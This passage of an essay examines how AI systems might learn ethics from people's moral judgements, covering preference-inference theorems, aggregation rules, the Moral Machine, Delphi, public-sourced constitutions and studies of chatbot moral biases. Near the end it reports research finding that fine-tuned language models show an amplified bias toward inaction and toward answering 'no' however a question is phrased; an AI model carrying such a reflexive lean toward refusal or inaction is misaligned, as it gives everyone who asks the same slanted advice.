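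Arbital recommends that the AI leave a matter alone when people's volitions fail to agree. People might never agree about pizza toppings, for example, though nearly everyone would want to avoid extinction. Leaving the matter alone is sensible for pizza, since each person can choose her own toppings. It is less helpful for a runaway trolley, because doing nothing also determines who dies.

The proposal faces the same problem of how far to idealise people's attitudes, and Arbital concedes that even "know more" seems to be a value-laden term. Different ways of extrapolating could therefore give different answers.

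### Two explanations of the same survey

A verdict on a case is not yet a value. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values as criteria that people use in making choices and that are not merely instrumental. Different criteria can lead to the same verdict, particularly if people make mistakes in applying them. Here are two explanations of why 80% of people reject pushing in Footbridge:

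| | Means model | Lives model |
|---|---|---|
| What the 80% value | Not using people as means | Saving the most lives |
| How they err | They don't | They recoil from physical force |
| Why the other 20% disagree | They have different values | They don't recoil, or they overcome it |
| What an AI acting on the majority's values should do | Leave the man alone | Push him |

Both models fit the survey perfectly, but the difference between them would matter for an AI system that had to act on people's values rather than only predict their answers.

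Asking about more cases may not settle which model is right, because a defender of either one can explain away an unexpected judgement. In Trapdoor, the bystander drops the man onto the track by working a switch, so nobody touches him. The means model predicts that most people will still object, and the lives model predicts that most will not. If most people accept the drop, a defender of the means model could say that people overlook the fact that they are using someone when they do it from a distance. If most people object, a defender of the lives model could add another error, such as an aversion to any plan that requires someone's death. Either addition may look contrived, but it would make both models fit both cases.

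Questionnaires about general values do not solve this problem. Kierans and colleagues observe that a person who cares a great deal about harm might add up harms as a utilitarian does, or might refuse to use anyone merely as a means, regardless of the total harm.

### Why simplicity does not settle it

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that this problem is general. They describe a person using three things:

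- A reward function *R* gives a number to each action in each situation, representing how much she values it.
- A planner *p* turns her values into behaviour, and includes all her biases.
- A policy π specifies what she does in every situation.

A planner *p* and a reward function *R* together explain a person's behaviour if *p*(*R*) = π, where π is the policy the person follows. The theorem is that for every policy π and every reward function *R*, there is a planner *p* such that *p*(*R*) = π.

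To prove this, let *p* be a planner that produces the person's policy π whatever reward function it receives. Then the person's behaviour is compatible with any values. Answering a survey is a kind of behaviour, so the theorem applies to moral judgements too. The theorem also assumes that the observer already knows the person's whole policy, so asking her more questions would not help.

Scientists often face several theories that fit the data, and they usually prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore ask which explanations of a person's behaviour are simplest, measured by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward function. The simplest include these absurd ones:

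- She values nothing, and her planner produces her behaviour anyway.
- She values doing exactly what she does, and is perfectly rational.
- She disvalues doing exactly what she does, and always makes the worst choice.

Any explanation must contain enough information to reproduce her behaviour, so none can be much shorter than a description of that behaviour. The absurd explanations add only a line or two to the description. Armstrong and Mindermann argue, but do not prove, that a realistic one must add much more, because it has to specify each bias and its strength. In one experiment, for instance, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine.

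We also cannot distinguish a person's values from their opposites by choosing the simplest explanation of her behaviour. If we take a realistic model of someone who values saving lives, reverse the sign of all her values, and have her planner reverse them again before she acts, the model predicts the same behaviour and its program is barely longer. But it now describes someone who values people's deaths and is systematically bad at bringing them about.

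The argument depends on the programming language, because the realistic account could be the shortest in a sufficiently peculiar language. But choosing a language for that reason requires already knowing which account is realistic. The theorem is a problem for anyone who wants to correct people's mistakes, but not for a researcher who only wants to know what people now judge, because she needs to know their policy but not what produces it.

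### What added assumptions can do

People infer one another's values every day, and their conclusions often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer from this that people share "normative assumptions", beliefs about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. People could not have acquired these beliefs from observation alone.

One possible assumption concerns how a person reaches her decisions. In their example, Alice is playing poker with Bob. Only one unlikely pair of cards could beat her hand, but Bob is playing confidently. She decides to call. If she wants money, she may be relying on the odds. If she wants to flatter Bob by losing, she may be relying on his confidence as a sign that he has the better hand. Her choice is the same either way, but if we could see whether her reasoning used the cards or Bob's manner, we could tell what she wanted. Experiments on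 what drives moral verdicts could help similarly. They might show that people respond to physical force in Footbridge, but we would still need an assumption to classify that response as an error rather than a value.

A common assumption in machine learning is that people are noisily rational, or "Boltzmann rational", meaning that they choose better options more often but not always. The probability of choosing an option with value *V* is then proportional to e^(β*V*), where β measures how reliably the person chooses. If we treat the survey as 1,000 choices by people with the same values, the 80–20 split implies that

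β × (value of not pushing − value of pushing) = ln(80 ÷ 20) ≈ 1.39.

This could mean that people have a strong preference and answer carelessly, or that they have a weak preference and answer carefully. The model excludes the possibility that most people prefer pushing and make the same mistake, because it always treats the more popular answer as the more valued one. It therefore rules out the lives model without any evidence against it.

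Stronger assumptions allow stronger conclusions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) studies how to infer the preferences of someone who is still learning to act well. If we assume only that her performance improves enough over time, we generally can't infer all her preferences, because she may show little about how she ranks the options she rejects. If we assume Boltzmann rationality, we get guarantees about the accuracy of the inference, but people don't really fit that model, since they would have to know the value of every option exactly.

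Researchers can also assume what people value and infer something else, such as their beliefs. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mentions a server who gets a reward of 1 for winning a game and 0 otherwise. If researchers fix this reward and restrict what the server might believe, they can infer the server's beliefs from the server's choices. Likewise, if we knew that people cared only about saving lives, we could use their answers about Footbridge to measure how strongly they recoil from force.

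An error model that represents particular biases can work better than assuming that people are rational, according to earlier research cited in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026). But the same paper warns against discounting every answer to a question that tends to elicit bias, because some people avoid the bias. For example, if we gave little weight to all answers about Footbridge, we would also discount people who condemn the push for a reason that has nothing to do with force. Collecting more answers does not remove the need for an error model. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) notes that researchers often treat people's biases as flaws in the data that better collection will fix, but better collection does not fix a bias that affects everyone in the same way.

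The most promising assumption seems to be that people can tell us which of their judgements are errors, because it relies on their own standards rather than the researcher's. If respondents say that physical force shouldn't matter, for example, we could discount their verdicts on Footbridge. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's assessments of their own values and rationality also vary with things like the order of the questions, so these answers need an error model too.

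### Philosophical positions as error models

Most positions in the debate about moral intuitions amount to different error models. Realists take the hidden quantity to be what is right, while people who hold an attitude-dependent view take it to be what some person or group values.

| Position | Assumption about error | What to infer from the 80% |
|---|---|---|
| Parity | The public err about as often as philosophers | Some evidence that pushing is wrong |
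| Expertise defence | Lay people err more than ethicists | Little, until we know what ethicists think |
| First-personal method | A thinker can examine her own reasons but not a survey respondent's | At most, a reason to think again |
| Greene and Singer | Physical force distorts verdicts | No reason to think pushing is wrong |
| Huemer | Verdicts on emotive cases err more than formal principles | Evidence that a conflicting formal principle may outweigh |
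| Street | A judgement is mistaken if it fails scrutiny by the person's other judgements | Nothing firm until we know those other judgements |
| Velleman's relativism | A person can be wrong about her community's mores | A guide to what is wrong in the respondents' community |

A programmer who chooses a statistical method may take a side without noticing, because giving everyone's answers equal weight fits parity, while giving trained annotators more weight fits the expertise defence.

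Framing effects are errors on almost any of these views, but they do not reveal which of a person's inconsistent answers to discard.

### From "is" to "ought"

In *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (2018), Tae Wan Kim, Thomas Donaldson and John Hooker raise a more basic objection to learning ethics from people's judgements, which is that facts about what people do or think do not by themselves imply anything about what anyone ought to do. They contrast a machine that is as honest as the average person with one that is always honest, apart from well-known exceptions such as lying to a murderer. They call the first approach mimetic, because it imitates people, and the second anchored, because it starts from an ethical value. Imitation copies people's faults, and voting does not remove them. Pennsylvania's constitutional convention of 1837–38, for example, voted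 77 to 45 to deny Black men the vote.

A designer could argue from the values people hold to how a machine ought to behave by adding the premise that machines ought to have our values. The argument would then be valid, but Kim, Donaldson and Hooker (2019) reply in *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* that people do not themselves want to have all the values they observe in others. They add that if designers keep bad behaviour out of the training data, the machine's ethics come from the designers' principles, which the designers should state and defend. For example, the Moral Machine's dilemmas left out race, which Kim and colleagues regard as a moral choice that also makes the results a less accurate record of what people prefer.

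*Taking Principles Seriously* (Kim, Hooker and Donaldson, 2021) argues that using ethicists' judgements does not solve the problem, because we would need independent principles to know whether the ethicists were right. It proposes deriving principles from ethical theory and using observation only to apply them. One principle is that a person's reasons for acting must be consistent with everyone who has those reasons acting the same way. Suppose someone steals a watch from a shop because she wants it and can get away with it. If everyone with those reasons stole, shops would tighten security and she could not get away with it, so the theft violates the principle. A poll could help establish what shops would do, but not whether the principle is correct.

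Kim and colleagues' objection shows that we cannot deduce what is right from a survey alone, but not that surveys are never evidence of it. Someone who thinks people are more likely to condemn an act if it is wrong can use people's answers to update her beliefs about whether it is wrong. That premise is partly normative and needs its own defence, but so does any principle that Kim and colleagues would use instead. A man who shops early because the shop is quiet at that hour seems to fail their test, since it would not be quiet if everyone with that reason came early. They could describe his reasons differently so that he passes, but they would do so because they judge that he does nothing wrong.

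Gabriel agrees that we cannot make AI ethical just by learning from people's choices, but he denies that the main task is to find the true moral theory. Even if somebody found it, evidence and argument would probably not persuade everyone, and building the theory into a powerful technology would impose it on those who disagreed. He would rather look for principles that people with different moral beliefs could accept as fair. One candidate is human rights, which some people support because they think life is sacred and others because they think these rights promote welfare.

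If the aim is legitimacy, people's answers matter even if they are a poor guide to moral truth. But researchers would then need to ask people which rules they could accept. A survey in which 80% condemn pushing does not show that the other 20% could accept a rule against it. An appeal to legitimacy also needs moral premises. Gabriel starts from the conviction that people are free and equal, and he would not let a society use AI oppressively just because most of its members approved. Far more people accept these premises than accept any complete moral theory.

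### Combining judgements is a moral choice

A designer who wants to respect everyone's views still has to combine them, so someone must choose whose views count, how to measure them and which rule to use. Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue that this moves the moral decision into those choices, where it may be harder to see.

The choice of rule can determine the result. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 100 people rank three policies for an AI that controls trolleys. "Never" forbids killing one person to save others, "divert" allows rescues like the one in Switch but not the one in Footbridge, and "minimise" requires the AI always to minimise deaths.

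| Number of people | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | Never | Divert | Minimise |
| 35 | Minimise | Divert | Never |
| 25 | Divert | Minimise | Never |

If the policy with the most first choices wins, the AI will never sacrifice anyone. In a run-off between the top two, the supporters of "divert" switch to "minimise", which wins by 60 to 40. But "divert" beats each of the others head-to-head, by 60 to 40 against "never" and 65 to 35 against "minimise". The rankings are the same throughout, so the designer cannot tell from them which rule to use.

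The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that no rule for combining people's rankings of three or more options can meet all of a short list of reasonable-looking conditions. Two of these conditions are that the group should prefer one option to another if everyone in it does, and that no single person should dictate the result. Anyone designing such a rule therefore has to decide which condition to give up.

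Bargaining rules can have worse consequences. Yudkowsky's 2023 note on Arbital describes a problem that Thomas Cederborg found in one proposal for combining people's volitions, in which a randomly chosen person would decide everything if negotiations failed. Suppose 1% of people sincerely want to create a hell for everyone else, and that others regard this hell as 100 times as bad as a good future is good. The expected value of failed negotiations for an ordinary person is then

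0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01.

This is slightly worse than getting nothing, so the 1% could demand almost everything in return for not creating hell. Yudkowsky accepts that this is enough reason to reject the proposal.

Some questions may not call for a collective answer. Baum and Slavkovik imagine someone who thinks nudity is wrong and wants her phone to block images of it. If the phone followed the average user's view instead, it would override her judgement about something that is arguably hers to decide. The economist Amartya Sen showed that letting individuals make even a few such decisions can conflict with choosing what everyone in the group prefers.

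Baum and Slavkovik think designers often need aggregation when people disagree, but they want designers to state their assumptions and let others challenge them. The public could help choose the aggregation rule, but before any vote on it, somebody would have to decide who may vote and how to count the votes.

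## What happened when AI systems were built on people's moral judgements

In June 2016, researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and elsewhere opened the Moral Machine website, where visitors chose whom a self-driving car should spare. *The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) analysed 39.61 million decisions from 233 countries and territories.

Awad and colleagues' main reason for asking the public was practical. Even if ethicists agreed on how self-driving cars should behave, their agreement would be useless if citizens rejected it and refused to buy the cars. This argument doesn't require the public's judgements to be right. But Awad and colleagues also hoped that people would settle these moral questions together and have machines follow the answers, which gives the public's judgements much more authority.

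### What the Moral Machine measured

Visitors judged accidents in sets of 13. One accident in each set was random. The other 12 compared people who differed in sex, age, fitness or social status, or compared humans to pets, or a larger group to a smaller one. The program also varied whether the car had to swerve, whether the victims were passengers or pedestrians, and whether the pedestrians were crossing legally. The program varied these features at random, so the researchers could estimate how much each one affected people's choices.

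They measured each preference as a difference between two probabilities. Visitors were 49 percentage points more likely to spare younger characters than older ones. Since the car always killed one group and spared the other, visitors must have spared the younger group about 75% of the time.

The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Visitors also tended to spare women, fit people and people of high status. The preference for the young was weaker in a cluster of mostly East Asian and Islamic countries and stronger in a cluster that included Latin America. People favoured high-status characters more in countries with greater economic inequality, which suggests that some answers reflected habits respondents might not defend.

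The visitors had chosen to take part and were not representative of their countries' populations, so Awad and colleagues warned policymakers not to treat the results as conclusive evidence of what societies prefer. Awad and colleagues also did not claim that policymakers must follow public opinion. In 2017, a German ethics commission had ruled out distinguishing between victims by personal features such as age. They replied only that a government with such a rule should be ready to explain it when a car kills a child to spare someone older.

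Specialists thought some of the public's choices were plainly wrong. In Scientific American's *Survey Polls the World*, the transport researcher Noah Goodall gave the example of sparing dogs over criminals.

### When people could choose equal treatment

A visitor who thought that cars should ignore age had no way to say so. She could choose on other grounds, and if enough visitors had done this, the preference for the young would have disappeared. If only some did, the preference would have weakened but remained. For example, if half of the choices had ignored age and the other half had always favoured the young, visitors would still have spared the young 75% of the time.

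Bigman and Gray (2020), in *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, tested what happens when people can ask for equal treatment. They surveyed 2,352 people in the United States and Britain, with samples chosen to resemble each country's population. One group had to say, for example, whether cars should kill men to save women or the reverse. The other group could also answer that cars should treat men and women equally. In the first group, 87.7% chose to save women, while 97.9% of the second group chose equal treatment.

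Awad, Dsouza and colleagues objected to this study's wording in their reply. The first two answers mentioned killing and the third did not. An equally accurate third answer would have been that the car should "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people", which sounds much worse. Bigman and Gray had tried a more neutral wording in a second survey, where the third answer was to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. With this wording, support for equality was 16 to 27 percentage points lower on half of the questions, but it was still 92.6% for sex and 84.7% for social status.

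The Moral Machine team also had unpublished data from 585,531 visitors who had set sliders to show how much each feature should matter. The most common setting for sex, fitness and social status was the middle, which meant equal treatment, but most people still favoured the young. The slider settings for status contradicted the same visitors' choices about accidents. Awad and colleagues suggest that those choices revealed a bias that people would not want a car to act on.

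The sliders are better evidence of what people endorse than the accident scenarios are, but each slider started at an estimate based on the visitor's earlier choices, which may have pulled her answer towards those choices. The two teams agree that most people reject discrimination by sex or status, but public opinion on age remains unclear. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's respondents wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while most Moral Machine visitors wanted to favour children. The studies used different samples as well as different questions, so wording may not explain the whole gap.

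Even if everyone voted for equal treatment, a programmer would still have to choose between different ways of providing it. Suppose a car will hit a woman if it stays on course and a man if it swerves. The car could choose at random or always stay on course. Both rules ignore sex, but only the first gives the two people an equal chance. Paulo, Kirchmair and Bigman (2025), in *Impartiality Preferences in Sacrificial Moral Dilemmas Involving Autonomous Vehicles*, call a decision impartial if victims' personal features do not influence it. In their experiment, people could choose to save one person, save the other, or follow an impartial rule. Impartiality was the main preference, and people found staying on course more attractive than choosing at random.

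This result answers a question missing from both earlier surveys, but it leaves others open. For example, a car might kill both a mother and her child if it stays on course, but only one of them if it swerves. For such cases, Paulo and colleagues suggest combining rules, such as choosing at random among the options that save the most lives. Each improvement to the survey has made the public's view look more like a set of principles, which people can state only if the survey includes the right options.

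### Delphi

The Moral Machine measured nine preferences about one kind of accident. Delphi, an AI system that researchers at the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington released in 2021, was meant to predict people's judgement of almost any everyday situation. It answered "it's good" to "helping a friend" and "it's bad" to "helping a friend spread fake news".

Delphi is a language model, a program that learns patterns in text. Its makers started with a model that had already learned from general text and common-sense questions, then trained it on 1.7 million examples of moral judgements, which they called the Commonsense Norm Bank. Jiang, Hwang and colleagues explain in *Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* that the examples came from existing collections, and that the people who supplied the judgements were mostly educated, white Americans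 doing paid online tasks.

The 1.7 million examples contain far fewer independent judgements, because the researchers turned statements into questions, added background details and changed the grammar. They also reversed many judgements. For example, they turned "it is kind to protect the feelings of others" into a second example, in which the correct response was to reject "it is rude to protect the feelings of others". This helps a program handle different wordings, but it adds no evidence about protecting people's feelings.

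### What 93% accuracy means

Jiang and colleagues report that Delphi was 92.8% accurate on situations it had not seen in training. GPT-4, a much larger general-purpose model from OpenAI, scored 79.5% without worked examples. The earlier paper, *Can Machines Learn Morality?* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2021), shows where the 92.8% comes from. Three online workers judged whether each answer was plausible, and the majority accepted 91.2% of Delphi's free-form answers and 94.3% of its yes-or-no answers. When Delphi sorted actions into good, bad and neutral, it matched the recorded label only 80.4% of the time, partly because the line between good and neutral is unclear.

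All these figures measure agreement with people. Writing in Nautilus, the cognitive scientist Jim Davies pointed out that "accuracy" here means recreating human morality rather than getting right and wrong correct. The difference can be large. Suppose, with invented numbers, that people's yes-or-no answers are right 80% of the time, that a system matches them 93% of the time, and that its mismatches have nothing to do with whether people are right. Then

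share of the system's answers that are right = 0.93 × 0.8 + 0.07 × 0.2 ≈ 0.76.

A system that matched people perfectly would reach 80%. To do better, it would have to disagree with people where they are wrong, and this test would count every such disagreement as a mistake.

Some of Delphi's answers failed to predict people's moral judgements. It gave "okay" for performing genocide "if it creates jobs", and for torturing a cat "if others don't see it". It also gave "okay" for practising drums at 12:15 in the afternoon but "rude" for practising at 12:30. Hardly anyone judges this way, so these answers are mistakes on any view of what Delphi was for.

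Other failures may have accurately reflected people's attitudes. Davies found that Delphi accepted telling a Christian that God does not exist but condemned telling a Muslim the same. Jiang and colleagues combined 38 human rights with 213 social groups to make about 8,000 statements, such as "poor people have the right to own property". Delphi rejected 1.3% of them, most often those about poor or homeless people and people from places such as North Korea. When the researchers wrote "should have the right" instead, the figure dropped to 0.2%. Many of the rejections may therefore have described an unjust world rather than endorsed it.

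The researchers reduced these errors by collecting further judgements on 78,131 queries from the public, many of them about race, sex and other identities. The share of rejected statements fell from 1.3% to 0.7%. Online workers made the new judgements, but the researchers had to decide that the old data needed correcting on equality. They admit that using the Universal Declaration of Human Rights as a standard excludes some opinions, such as those of people who support slavery. Most people will welcome that exclusion, but it means that Delphi's developers, like the screeners in collective reflective equilibrium, relied on their own moral views.

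### How much of Rawls is in Delphi

Jiang and colleagues say that Rawls's 1951 decision procedure foreshadowed their method, because he proposed finding patterns in many people's verdicts. The comparison is fair up to a point, since their system, Delphi, also starts from verdicts about cases rather than from a theory. One of the researchers, Rini, has worked on philosophical expertise, which bears on whose verdicts to trust.

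But Rawls would have discarded much of the Norm Bank, because online workers often judged a phrase of a few words, and such verdicts fall well short of considered judgements. He also wanted principles that people could discuss, whereas Delphi's training produced 11 billion numerical settings that predict verdicts but cannot be read as principles. Delphi therefore tests whether a program can learn the public's verdicts, but it does not test Rawls's idea that principles which fit competent verdicts deserve our acceptance.

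A later version came closer to reflective equilibrium. Given "mass genocide for greater good", it splits the description into parts and collects Delphi's verdicts on the parts and on rewordings of the whole. It adds verdicts from ten general rules proposed by the philosopher Bernard Gert, such as "do not kill". It then searches for the judgement that leaves the fewest serious contradictions, and in this case it condemns the genocide. This version was 3.7% more accurate on difficult queries from the public and 2.0% less accurate on the Norm Bank. It can discard a verdict that conflicts with a rule, but it cannot revise the rules.

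### Is a moral prediction also a moral claim?

Within weeks of Delphi's release, critics argued in *A Word on Machine Ethics* (2021) that averaging people's opinions cannot replace the debate through which moral views develop. Talat, Blix and colleagues (2022) expanded the argument in *On the Machine Learning of Ethical Judgments from Natural Language*.

Delphi's makers called it a descriptive model, meaning that it reports what people think. Talat and colleagues reply that an answer such as "it's wrong" is itself a moral judgement, whatever the makers intended. They add that if the aim were only to describe opinion, the makers should have shown that Delphi does this better than surveys and other standard social science methods.

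They also reject the idea that a crowd can find moral truth by averaging. When visitors to a fair guessed the weight of an ox, weighing it showed that their average guess was very close, but there is no similar way to check a moral answer. Large parts of Europe's population hold prejudiced views about Roma people, and a program that learned from them could repeat those views as if they were correct. Past majorities accepted slavery, and dissenters helped change their minds, but dissenters have nobody to argue with when a program gives the answers. The online workers it learned from don't know how it uses their answers, so it is also unclear who is responsible when it is wrong.

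Jiang and colleagues answered these objections in a later version of their first paper. They compare Delphi to the World Values Survey, which has reported moral opinions from many countries since 1981 without prescribing them. Claiming that people should follow Delphi's answers would require a further argument, which they do not make, and they say that nobody should use it as a moral authority. They also note that ethics normally starts from contradictory judgements, which reflective equilibrium is meant to resolve.

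The reply about contradictions is convincing, but the comparison with a survey is weaker. A survey result, such as 62% of Americans calling an act wrong, shows whose view it is and how many people disagree. Delphi's answer was only "it's wrong". Its designers could have met much of the objection by showing the predicted split, so that readers would at least know there was something to debate. Jiang and colleagues list this as an aim for future work.

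Talat and colleagues' point about the ox shows that nobody can verify a moral average, but the average could still carry evidence. Jiang and colleagues suggest that a realist could see averaging as a way of approaching moral truth, much as the average of many people's guesses at the number of marbles in a jar can be close to the right number. That works only if people's errors mostly cancel out, and the prejudice against Roma people is an example of errors that don't.

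### Asking for principles and reasons

Delphi learned mainly from verdicts, which do not show what people value or why. Three later projects asked for more.

In *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024), Huang, Siddarth, Lovitt and colleagues asked roughly 1,000 Americans for general rules for a chatbot. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, already trained them with a "constitution", a list of principles that a model uses to compare possible responses. Participants cast more than 38,000 votes on short statements about how an AI system should behave, and could add their own statements. The researchers looked for statements with support across the different groups of voters, rewrote them as principles and trained a model on those principles.

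The public's constitution and Anthropic's own overlapped by about half. The public's put more emphasis on objectivity and on making the system accessible to people with disabilities. The model trained on it did about as well as a comparison model on tests of language and mathematics, but showed less social bias on a standard test.

Requiring support across groups has a similar drawback to Cosker-Rowland's standard, because people agree most easily on vague statements. They can all want a chatbot to be objective and still disagree about whether a particular answer on abortion is objective. The experiment shows that a company can train a working model on principles from the public, but it doesn't show that the public would agree about how the model applies them.

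In *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman tried to find the values behind people's verdicts. They asked 500 Americans how ChatGPT should respond to divisive requests, including one from a person who wanted advice about an abortion. A chatbot interviewed each participant about what was important to pay attention to in such a situation, and wrote the answer down as a value. Participants then considered a person who had moved from one value to another, and said whether that person had become wiser. When enough of them said yes, the researchers drew an arrow from the first value to the second. They call the resulting network the moral graph, and a model should give priority to the values that the arrows lead to.

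About 89% of participants felt well represented by the process, and about as many thought the final graph was fair, even if their own value was not judged the wisest. On abortion, values from women who had sought advice about it themselves often ranked near the top, although nobody had told participants to give those women more weight.

This result bears on the debate about expertise, because Rawls and the defenders of trained philosophers choose the judges in advance, while the moral graph lets ordinary people recognise good judgement. It also fits Chappell's view that people who have lived through a situation have something to teach the rest of us. But participants can only reward what looks like wisdom to them, so a shared prejudice could shape the arrows as easily as it shapes a verdict. The chatbot that interviewed people and put their values into words may also have influenced them.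 Most participants found the process fair, which is good evidence that it is legitimate but much weaker evidence that the top values are right.

In 2025, OpenAI took a third approach, asking more than 1,000 people around the world to compare possible responses to contentious requests and explain their preferences. It then compared those preferences with its Model Spec, the document that describes how the company wants its models to behave. Participants mostly agreed with the document, and OpenAI changed some passages where they did not.

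Here the public reviewed principles that a company had already written. In Baderin's terms, the public supplied judgements about cases, while the company supplied the principles and did the revising. People's explanations of why they dislike a response help the company tell whether they object to the principle or only to how the model applied it. But the company decided which objections deserved a change, so the exercise tested the company's document against public opinion without giving the public control of the document.

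### Chatbots with biases of their own

Many people now take moral questions to general-purpose chatbots, which learn from enormous amounts of human writing and from further training by their makers. According to research that Kierans and colleagues cite, people see such systems as comparable to expert ethicists. Experiments suggest that chatbots' moral judgements differ systematically from people's, though one might expect them to be a rough average of the judgements in the training data.

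In *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making* (2025), Cheung, Maier and Lieder gave the same dilemmas to several language models and to a representative sample of 285 Americans. The models were more altruistic than people when self-interest conflicted with the common good. When a moral rule conflicted with better consequences, the models showed a stronger omission bias, meaning they favoured doing nothing more often than people did.

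In a second experiment, most of the models tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question, a bias that people did not share. A model might say "no" both to someone who asked whether to act and to someone who asked whether to refrain from acting in the same situation. Both biases appeared again in everyday dilemmas adapted from an online forum. Cheung and colleagues compared models before and after the training that turns them into chatbots and found that this training was the likely source of the biases.

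This framing effect may do more harm than a similar bias in people. People who err in different directions partly correct one another, but a popular chatbot gives the same slanted advice to everyone who asks. A thousand answers from one model are also weaker evidence than a thousand survey responses, because they share the model's bias, much as Barnett's million people all judge a chicken's sex by its strut.

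Legitimate context can also change a model's answers. In *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (March 2026), Sauter and Schirmer tested 22 language models on dilemmas where someone could break a moral rule to achieve something good. They then added one of three kinds of detail to each dilemma and measured how much more often the models chose to break the rule. They also surveyed 132 people about 20 of the dilemmas.

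| Detail added to the dilemma | Example | Increase in rule-breaking among people | Rank among people | Rank among models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The benefit of breaking the rule | It would prevent greater loss of life | 8 percentage points | 3rd | 1st |
| A vivid description of suffering | Terrified screams | 11 percentage points | 2nd | 2nd |
| A close relationship | The hostages are your family | 12 percentage points | 1st | 3rd |

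Nearly all the models became more willing to break the rule, typically by 5 to 15 percentage points. On average, the models responded most to what affected people least. Models that agreed with people about the original dilemmas did not necessarily change their answers when people did. One small model matched people's view on only 35% of the original dilemmas but tracked changes in their views better than several models that had matched more.

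The human sample was small, so the order of the three effects among people is uncertain. The result still shows a weakness in tests like Delphi's. A system can match people's verdicts on a fixed list of cases for different reasons, and the difference will show only when the cases change. The means and lives models raised the same problem for survey respondents.

Sauter and Schirmer could also make models more or less sensitive to context by adjusting the models' internal activity. They suggest that a legal assistant might need to stick to rules, while a personal assistant might need to care about relationships. That may be sensible, but the developer then has to choose how sensitive a model should be, and can't make that choice from the data alone. People's answers show that they favour their families, but some philosophers, including Singer, think we should distrust this sort of intuition.

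Most research has not tested for such differences. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, reviewed 69 papers on the moral competence of language models. All but one asked models for verdicts, and 52 compared the verdicts with a reference standard, such as the answers of online workers or experts. Only 33 asked for justifications, and only 10 checked whether a verdict that differed from the standard might still be reasonable. Almost every paper gave the model a description in which someone had already picked out the morally relevant facts.

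Snoswell and colleagues argue that reasonable people disagree about many moral questions, so there is often no single right answer to compare a model's answer with. They would rather test whether a model notices what matters, reasons well and can work within different moral outlooks. Philosophers can judge some of this without agreeing on verdicts; for example, utilitarians and their opponents can both see that an argument overlooks one of the people affected. But they will still disagree about which facts matter, so even a test of reasoning needs some moral assumptions.

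### Intuitions in Claude's constitution

In its constitution for its Claude models, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to approach moral questions with the humility appropriate to open scientific ones, without committing it to one moral theory. It also asks Claude to adjust principles and intuitions in light of each other. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, though the constitution does not use the term.

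The constitution also gives special weight to values that most people share, such as opposition to murder, torture and exploitation. Claude may reach unusual conclusions when discussing ethics, but by default it should behave conventionally. If an argument leads to a conclusion that seriously conflicts with those shared values, Claude should take this as a strong sign that its reasoning has gone wrong, however persuasive each step seems.

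This rule treats agreement as evidence about whether a particular reasoner is reliable. If a person finds that her argument permits torture, either nearly everyone is mistaken or she is. When the reasoner is a new kind of system whose reasoning people can't yet check well, the mistake is usually more likely to be the system's. But in a society that accepted slavery, an AI system following this rule would have treated a sound argument for abolition as a warning sign. Letting Claude argue for unpopular conclusions without acting on them reduces this problem, since people can hear the argument and decide whether to change their minds.
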